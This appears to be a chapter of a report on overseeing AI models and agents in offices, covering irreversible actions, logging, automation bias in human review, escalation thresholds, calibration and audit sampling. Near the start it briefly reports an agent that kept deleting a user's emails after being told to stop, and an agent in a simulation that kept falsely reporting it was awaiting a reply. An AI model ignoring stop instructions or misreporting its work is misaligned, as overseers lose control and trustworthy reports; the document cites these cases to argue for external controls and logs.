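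A restored agent may repeat an action, such as a payment. Conventional software prevents this by giving every attempt at the same payment the same identifier, so the bank can reject duplicates. An agent writes a new request each time, which may not match the old identifier.

If an action can't be reversed, the operator can delay it and notify the person affected. For example, the operator can wait a day before a new email address takes effect and send a notice to the old one, so the owner has time to object. This would have done little to protect an account that nobody had used since 2017, unless someone was still reading its email. A delay also keeps a real owner locked out for longer, and in moderation it leaves a dangerous post visible.

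The control for cancelling an agent's actions must also be outside the model. The Decoder reports that Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, told an agent to stop deleting her emails, but it continued. Cutting off the agent's access to the mailbox would not have depended on the agent following her instruction.

Complete logs help staff find and repair the damage. They should record the input, the model version, the action the model requested and what the outside system then did. Wang and colleagues note that agent software often doesn't record which outside actions have already taken effect. The agent's own account can't replace these logs, since the agent in the simulated company kept reporting that it was waiting for an answer from Alex Turner.

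Logs should also cover the software around the model. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent for most of these runs.

A log is useful only if someone acts on it. The Instagram takeovers averaged about 460 a day, which could easily go unnoticed among legitimate password resets on a platform of that size. An alert whenever a reset link was sent to an address not on file could have exposed the problem the first time it happened. Without a record of what the intruders opened, even a thorough investigation can't answer some questions, and Meta has said it can't determine what information they viewed or stole.

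## Do human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Suppose a model gets 5% of cases wrong and a person reviews every decision. The reviewer corrects 40% of the model's errors but overturns 2% of its correct decisions. The missed errors make up 3% of all cases (0.05 × 0.6), and the reviewer's own mistakes add 1.9% (0.95 × 0.02). Review therefore lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%.

In general, if the model's error rate is e, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share w of its correct decisions, the final error rate is

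e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review lowers the error rate only if c/w is greater than (1 − e)/e. The table shows what the same reviewer would achieve with a worse model and a better one.

| Model's error rate | Error rate after review | How many times larger than w must c be? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.6% | 4 |
| 5% | 4.9% | 19 |
| 1% | 2.6% | 99 |

So a reviewer who improves a poor model's decisions can make a good model's decisions worse. For yes-or-no decisions, an office can check whether review helps without knowing the model's error rate, by having someone independent judge a sample of the decisions that reviewers overturned. Review lowers the error rate only if more than half of the overturned decisions were wrong. In the first example, the reviewer overturns 3.9% of all decisions, and just over half of these changes are right. The formula counts all errors equally, so an office that considers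 a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful grant has to give it more weight.

### Annotators who see the model's label

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers made over 7,000 annotations. The workers labelled excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme, such as people's reasons for getting vaccinated. Five workers labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw only the text, and others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either in a list or already highlighted on the form.

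On the New York excerpts, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 suggested were also given by a majority of the unassisted workers. Among workers who saw the suggestions, the figure was 81 to 87%. All five workers gave a suggested label 8% of the time without assistance and 38% of the time when it was already highlighted. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

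The suggestions could also have changed a study's findings. Unassisted workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, so data was the rarest personal motive. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions in a list found 19, and data tied for second most common.

Reviewed labels are also a poor test of the model that suggested them. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. A developer who switched to the reviewed labels as the reference would report a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed.

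The experiment can't show that the reviewed labels were worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and no expert provided a standard for comparison. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been good readings that the unassisted workers missed. But when five people have all seen the same suggestion, their judgments are not independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

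### Doctors who get faulty advice

Doctors have more expertise than crowd workers, and their cases more often have a right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

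The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores are averages over all six cases, the drop on the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large. The errors lowered scores even though these doctors had received 20 hours of training. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the faulty advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

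*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that a model made on its own. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical texts and cites them, and could then change their own. Over 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

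The doctors clearly improved, but the study's counts imply that CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time. As reviewers of CORA, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 34% of the cases it got wrong (c) and with a wrong answer in 10% of the cases it got right (w). At CORA's error rate of 12.5%, c would have had to be more than seven times w for their review to reduce errors. It was only about three times as large, so the final error rate was higher, at 17.4%. These were exam-style questions, and a doctor who can examine the patient might do better as a reviewer.

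Experts are sometimes good at rejecting a model's wrong output, even when its errors are rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an image model. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted judgements, and only 12 judgements met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an error. The system was not a language model, and the pathologists could compare each prediction directly with the tissue, which is easier than checking a summary against a 50-page transcript.

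### When the combination does worse than the model

The dermatology result fits a pattern that predates current language models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

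*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as they do in most annotation and moderation. In tasks where people created something, the combination seemed to do better than either alone, though this gain could be due to chance.

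When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a research team that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone correctly judged 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI, they reached 69% on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90% on the birds. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject better are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

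Most of these experiments used classifiers rather than language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that when the meta-analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, it found no overall gain or loss from combining people with AI, compared with whichever did better alone. But the meta-analysis team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, found a loss again. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, it estimates that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

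*AutoAnalysis* used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they can't rule out errors that the agents made consistently. The comparison with the better of the two is somewhat harsh, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be one that was high by luck. The average hides large differences between experiments, so an office can't use it to predict how its own reviewers will do.

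The loss may also come from people rejecting right answers, as well as accepting wrong ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people gave correct AI advice too little weight, and a 2024 study in which AI assistance made some readers better and others worse, with no reliable way to predict which. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore raise both c and w without lowering the final error rate.

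### Why reviewers miss errors

People tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who sees the label "hate speech" beside a post may start by looking for what makes it hateful. Anchoring doesn't require special trust in machines. Schroeder and colleagues told some workers that the suggestions came from AI and didn't tell others the source, and both groups adopted most of them.

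A fluent explanation can make even a wrong answer more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Doctors who were already leaning towards CORA's answer may have judged its citations more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations lowered doctors' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

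Reviewers may also stop checking closely if the system is usually right. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military explained automation bias as a result of divided attention, with people checking the system less when they also have other work to do. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases, a moderator who reviews 200 posts a day will see about two errors a day. A moderator who accepts every decision the model makes will be right 99% of the time and may never learn about the errors.

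In a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists often missed an AI system's mistakes after its early suggestions had given them reason to trust it. The researchers presented suggested ratings for 50 mammograms as the work of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

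Quotas limit what even an attentive reviewer can find. Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, said in the Financial Times that human overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, *In the Media*, 2025). A reviewer with 100 cases in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the reviewer can do at most 21. For errors that only a proper check reveals, the share caught (c) can't exceed 21%, however skilled the reviewer is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify.

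Loss of skill is a problem that develops more slowly. Moderators who only approve a model's decisions get less practice at making their own, and new recruits may never get any. This would matter because people add the most when they are better than the AI at the task. But the evidence is thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* finds warnings about skill loss mainly in opinion pieces and surveys, and *AutoAnalysis* cannot determine how working with AI affects skills over time.

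Finally, some reviewers are responsible for decisions that they have little power to change. Suppose an official can approve a model's recommendation with one click, but needs a written justification and a manager's consent to reject it. She can say she followed the system if she approves a bad recommendation, but she alone is responsible if she wrongly rejects a good one. She may therefore approve recommendations she doubts, and better training in spotting errors won't change that.

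### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do the checking the policies expect of them. As a result, Green argued, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them.

Suppose an agency wants to use a model that wrongly rejects one benefit claim in ten. Critics object, so the agency promises that an official will review every rejection, and the objections fade. Nobody measures how many wrong rejections the official catches. When a wrongly rejected claimant loses her home, the vendor points out that its product only gave advice, and the agency blames the official who signed. Without the promise of review, the agency might have had to fix the model or give it up.

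Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which agencies can change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) addresses the worry that oversight merely legitimises imperfect systems, and tries to define when oversight is effective. It judges oversight by whether it reduces risk, and ties effectiveness to whether overseers can bear moral responsibility and have suitable intentions. By this standard, an official with four minutes and no power to refuse is not an effective overseer, so her failure is little evidence of how an official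 with enough time and power would perform.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, concedes more to Green, accepting that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He argues for institutions that don't simply trust them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a research seminar, treats human oversight as one of several layers of safety. According to the paper, oversight can't deal with every risk and can introduce new ones, as when a reviewer overturns a correct decision.

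The trials since 2021 only partly support Green's first claim. Reviewers miss many errors, but the pathologists adopted few, and when a dermatology doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. The trials give stronger support to his demand for evidence, because reviewers' performance varies so much that an agency can't know whether its own reviewers help without measuring it. The Home Office pilot provided no such evidence for its interview summaries.

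His proposal would also delay use of the model, because public approval takes time. Meanwhile, people would continue to make the decisions without it, often badly, as the Home Office's own asylum checks show. An agency could meet part of his demand sooner by testing its reviewers in a small trial and publishing the results.

### What helps, and what it costs

Reviewers who decide before seeing the model's answer cannot anchor on it. Suppose a model mislabels 5% of cases in a yes-or-no task, a person working alone mislabels 10%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 14% of cases. If a third person, also wrong 10% of the time, settles these, the final error rate is 1.9%. This requires a full human judgement on every case and another on one case in seven, so the model saves no labour. If the model and the people tend to make the same mistakes, the error rate will be higher.

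Trial evidence for having reviewers judge first is limited. The dermatology doctors answered first and still gave up some right answers after seeing CORA's, and the study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer at the start. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial didn't show that either order was better than the AI alone. The case for judging first is strongest when the human labels will be used to test the model, since labels that the model has influenced aren't suitable for that.

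Another option is to show reviewers the evidence for an answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's output | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Average length |
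|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% | 63 words |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% | 209 words |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% | 189 words |

Radiologists got the best results with step-by-step reasoning, which required only some extra reading. But it doesn't seem to have helped them catch errors, since they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as when they saw the answer alone. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. In cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, the radiologists' advantage from step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

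All three outputs included a verdict. In a stricter version, the model would find the relevant passages and leave the verdict to the person. An asylum official, for example, would get page references but no summary or recommendation. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. The official would also need time to read the passages, and would still miss any that the model failed to find.

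A warning can direct attention to doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors trained in AI. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and shown a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

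The traffic light requires three more model calls per case, which cost little compared with a doctor's time. It may work less well on real errors. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, so the other models weren't especially likely to make the same ones, but models often share real errors, as they did with the TikTok comments about border control. A green light on a shared error could make reviewers less careful than they would be with no light.

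An office can measure c with seeded test cases, although these don't correct errors themselves. It plants wrong decisions with known answers among the real ones, counts how many its reviewers catch, and makes sure that none of the planted decisions takes effect. If the true figure is around 40%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 92 planted cases, or six hours of work at four minutes each. Ten reviewers who each get two planted cases a day would finish in a week.

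The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. Schroeder and colleagues included test questions that nearly everyone could answer, and workers failed about 12% of them whether or not they saw suggestions. The questions showed that people were paying attention, but not that the suggestions were changing their labels. The office also needs to check overturned decisions, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

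None of these trials varied how much time reviewers had or whether they could refuse the model's answer, so they don't measure the effect of either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of oversight work an overlooked part of the problem. Increasing review time from four minutes to ten per case, at 1,000 cases a day, would take about 24 full-time reviewers instead of ten, unless the office reviews fewer cases. Giving reviewers more authority to reject the model's answer would cost less. The office could require a short written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and stop counting rejected recommendations against a reviewer's productivity. It would still need to check a sample of the rejections, because some will be wrong.

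## Which cases should go to a person, and how many others must be checked?

An office that sends fewer cases to its reviewers can give them more time for each one. But it has to choose those cases well, and it still has to find out how often the model is wrong on the cases that nobody reviews. Passing a case to a person instead of letting the model decide it is usually called escalation.

### When a review is worth its cost

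Suppose the model has a probability q of being wrong on a case, an error costs L and a review costs r. If the model acts alone, the expected cost is qL. If a reviewer who never makes mistakes takes the case, the cost is r. The office should therefore escalate when

q > r / L

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the ratio of review cost to error cost (r/L) is 0.05, so the model should act alone only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the probability estimates are accurate. If the estimates are consistently too high or too low, the cost rises with the size of the bias.

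The threshold for human review should depend on how much harm an error would do. A platform might decide that it is worth 500 human reviews to avoid leaving up one credible death threat, and five to avoid wrongly removing one joke. Its model could then remove a possible joke without review if the probability that it broke the rules was at least 80%, but could leave up a possible threat without review only if the probability that it was harmless was at least 99.8%. Few offices can measure the harm of an error exactly, but any threshold implies an estimate. A platform that lets its model remove posts at 80%, for example, is treating a wrongful removal as no worse than five reviews.

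Reviewers also make mistakes. If they correct a share c of the model's errors and overturn a share w of its correct decisions, an escalated case costs r + q(1 − c)L + (1 − q)wL on average. Escalation is then worthwhile when

q > (r/L + w) / (c + w)

If a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and overturns 2% of correct decisions, with r/L still at 0.05, the right side is 0.07/0.42, or about 17%. The model should then act alone whenever it is at least 83% likely to be right, because this reviewer would miss most of its errors. If the reviewer corrects 90% of errors, the threshold rises to about 92%, so an office that improves its reviewers should also send them more cases. The office should measure c and w on escalated cases, which are probably harder than average.

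### Asking the model how sure it is

The rule requires an estimate of q for every case, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model for its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Escalation based on these estimates therefore misses hard cases and fills the reviewers' queue with easy ones.

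Suppose a model's stated confidence is 95% on a set of cases, but it is right on only 85% of them. If one error is as bad as the effort of 20 reviews, letting the model decide a case alone loses the equivalent of three reviews on average (0.15 × 20), while sending it to a perfect reviewer would take only one.

Models differ greatly in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that states 95% scores 0.0025 on a right answer and 0.9025 on a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, about twice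 the 0.1875 that a person would get by guessing among four answers and stating 25% each time.

Stated confidence can also be fairly accurate. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the median gap between confidence and accuracy was about seven percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5. For the other 16 language models it was more than 15 points, and DeepSeek V3.2 declined to give an estimate for 55% of texts. Even a seven-point gap matters at a strict threshold, because a model that is seven points too confident is wrong on 12% of the cases where it puts the risk of error at 5%.

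An average gap can also hide a much larger gap on one type of text. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the confidence of moderation models from the probabilities they assigned to their answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, which flags too many texts, the gap was 3 points on harmful texts and 73 points on harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B had the smallest overall gap but missed more harmful texts than any other model tested.

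Part of the problem may be that models' stated confidence doesn't reflect information they contain. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that was almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Using that signal requires access to a model's internal workings, which a company renting a model from a provider usually lacks.

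An office can correct a consistent bias in a model's confidence scores by checking a sample of its decisions. If people check 400 decisions scored at 95% and find 340 right, the office should treat a score of 95% as 85%. This correction doesn't help the office choose which cases to send to a person when nearly every case is scored at 95%, because right and wrong decisions then mostly have the same score.

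### Predicting errors from several signals

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small statistical model trained to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Zefr, asked nine language models whether a text or video fell into a category such as hate or violence. The models had to answer with one digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the definition did not settle the case.

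A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text before it produces one, so requiring a single-digit answer makes it possible to measure how close the model came to a different answer. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.52 and "0" a probability of 0.45, it came close to the opposite decision. The team calculated several signals from these probabilities, including the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and how evenly they were spread. They added the model's stated confidence and whether it had answered 2 or 3. They left out signals from written reasoning because asking the models to reason first made them more confident without improving calibration.

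The error predictor multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results. The team chose the weights by ridge regression, which fits them to past decisions that people have marked as right or wrong and penalises large weights. Many of the signals measure nearly the same thing, so without the penalty their weights could become large and unstable. A final step converts the sum into a probability that the decision is right. Training used about 3,500 labelled decisions for texts and 800 for videos.

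The gain was largest for GPT-4o mini on texts. The table gives the counts implied by the reported scores, for a test set of 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. It compares the predictor with the best single signal, the gap between the top two probabilities. Costs are in units of one error, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Policy | Errors escalated (of 150) | Correct decisions escalated (of 750) | Total cost if a review costs 0.64 of an error | Total cost if a review costs 0.05 of an error |
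|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Gap between top two probabilities | 117 | 214 | 245 | 50 |
| Error predictor | 105 | 43 | 140 | 52 |
| Escalate everything | 150 | 750 | 576 | 45 |

The predictor found slightly fewer errors than the gap alone but needed less than half as many reviews. About 71% of the decisions it escalated were wrong, compared with 35% for the gap.

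Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. They report that total cost falls from $127 with no escalation to $38, a much larger saving than the table shows. Their formula counts each caught error twice, because it leaves out the error's cost and then also subtracts it, so a perfect predictor would have a negative total cost. When each caught error counts once, the predictor saves about 7%, because at that ratio reviews cost almost as much as the errors they prevent. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, escalating everything is cheapest in this test, since one decision in six is wrong. Both methods would do better at that ratio with a stricter threshold. Real traffic may contain a much smaller share of errors, because the team fixed the number of errors in the test set.

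The predictor added less for better models. A standard measure of ranking is the probability that a right decision gets a higher score than a wrong one. For GPT-4o mini on texts, this probability rose from 84% with the best single signal to 93% with the predictor, but for GPT-4o it stayed at about 91%. On videos, it rose for only three of the nine models. The video test contained only 45 errors, so small differences there could be due to chance.

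Unlike a bare score, the "inconclusive" answers suggest who should get the case. If evidence is missing, the case should go to an experienced reviewer. If the definition doesn't settle the case, somebody has to clarify the policy, which may also resolve hundreds of similar cases.

### Letting the model decide when to ask

Many agents have no separate predictor. Their instructions tell them to ask a person when in doubt, so the model chooses its own threshold for asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this hidden threshold in eight models. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose between acting on it and escalating to a person.

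The prompt also gave the accuracy to expect, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. This threshold was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the larger Qwen3.5-397B, but 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

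The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But GPT-5-mini usually acts alone at 60% certainty, which is too low for an office that needs 95%. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, each decision the model makes alone at 60% certainty costs as much as eight reviews on average.

Without the accuracy figure, the models had to rely on their own estimates of their accuracy, which were too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were up to 27 points too high on toxic comments and up to 38 points too low on loans.

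The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also let the models reason longer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
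| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on.

However, this result depends on the prompt stating the accuracy. When the prompt omitted it, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its choices were right about 84% of the time. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, they were right only 48 to 68% of the time. The training had taught the model the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic without error, so an office gains more by leaving that step to software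 and improving the accuracy estimate.

### Errors that nobody escalates

Some errors will be on cases that look safe, however well an office chooses its threshold. In the test with GPT-4o mini, the predictor let through 45 of the 150 errors. A model that fails to recognize a new slur may rate a post containing it as confidently as it rates a harmless one.

An office can't tell from the escalated cases how many such errors there are. In the same test, 71% of the escalated decisions were wrong, compared with 6% of the others. The researchers could calculate the 6% because they had reference labels for every case. An office without such labels has to estimate this rate from an audit sample, a random sample of the model's finished decisions that people judge again. The auditors should judge these cases without seeing the model's answer.

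If the model's error rate is e, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An office that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n decisions without an error is 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without an error. A single error among 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

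Measuring a rate takes more cases than showing that it is low. For a margin of error d at 95% confidence, the office needs about

n = 1.96² × e(1 − e) / d²

If the rate is around 5%, estimating it to within one percentage point requires a sample of 1,825 cases. At four minutes each, one auditor would need about 17 seven-hour days. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The total number of decisions hardly affects the sample size as long as the sample is a small part of the total, so a precise audit is easier for a large platform than for a small agency.

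A platform can learn little about rare violations from an overall error rate. In the earlier example of a million posts, the model passed 941,000, including 500 that broke the rules. A random sample of 1,825 passed posts would contain about one of the 500, far too few to estimate recall. The platform can find more violations by sampling posts near the threshold more heavily. It has to give every post a known chance of selection and weight the results accordingly, as in the correction for research estimates.

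### Languages, groups and severity

A simple random sample also contains few cases from small groups. If 2% of a platform's posts are in Swahili, a sample of 1,825 will include about 36 of them. Even if the model got all 36 right, its error rate on Swahili posts could be nearly 8%.

Stratifying solves this by dividing the cases into groups before sampling and drawing a set number from each. With 300 cases per language, the platform could rule out error rates above 1% in each language where it found no errors. To get an overall rate, it weights each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions. Suppose the error rate is 3% in English (80% of posts), 15% in Swahili (2%) and 6% in all other languages (18%). The overall rate is 0.8 × 3 + 0.02 × 15 + 0.18 × 6, or about 3.8%. The unweighted average would be 8%.

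A sample designed to estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible can include too few cases from small groups to measure their error rates well. Neyman allocation, a classical method for designing such a sample, gives each group a number of cases proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. In this example, it would assign about 70 of 1,825 cases to Swahili, which leaves a margin of error of more than eight percentage points around the Swahili error rate. A platform that wants to know how well it treats Swahili speakers has to check more Swahili cases and accept a slightly less precise overall estimate.

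Severity is another reason to divide the sample. A benefits agency could audit 5% of decisions that stop a payment and 0.5% of those that continue one, because a wrongful stop can cause someone to lose their home. It could also separate claimants who used an interpreter from those who did not. But testing more groups produces more false alarms. If the agency tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the model is equally good on all of them, on average one will look worse by chance. A second sample from that group will usually show whether the problem is real.

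### An audit that can stop early

These calculations assume that the office fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. In practice, auditors see results as they arrive and want to stop when they have seen enough. An auditor who computes an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that lets auditors stop at any time. It can be understood as a set of bets. For each possible value of the error rate, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that this value is wrong. If the value is right, the bets are fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The method discards a value once the gambler betting against it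 reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. The 5% limit holds however long the betting continues, so the auditor can check the interval after each case.

The method also uses earlier audits to estimate how predictable the human judgement is for each new case, and it audits the less predictable cases more often. It still selects cases at random, and every case has a minimum chance of selection, so the method can correct for the uneven sampling and keep the interval valid even when the language models are badly biased.

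One test used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the same answer as people did, which was about 62% of the time. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. But a plain random sample of fixed size would need only about 360 labels for the same width. Being able to stop at any time requires many more labels, and an office doesn't need that option if it can commit to a sample size and analyze the results only once.

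Gao and colleagues also tested the popular shortcut of auditing cases on which several models disagree. In their simulations, it was markedly worse for estimating an average than giving every case an equal chance of being audited. Disagreement between models can still help find individual errors, but it was a poor guide to where human labels would improve the estimate most. Intervals from the adaptive method remained valid when all the simulated models failed on the same 8% of cases, but their validity depends on error-free human labels and a stream of cases that doesn't change over time.

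### Can another model do the checking?

A language model could check every decision for a fraction of what auditors cost. Like the critic in an annotation pipeline, it works only if its errors differ from those of the model it checks.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The study also had 20 models rank real CVs. In a simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared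 with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of these applicants were probably poor matches for the job, but the others could not rely on a different firm's model to correct the first one's mistake.

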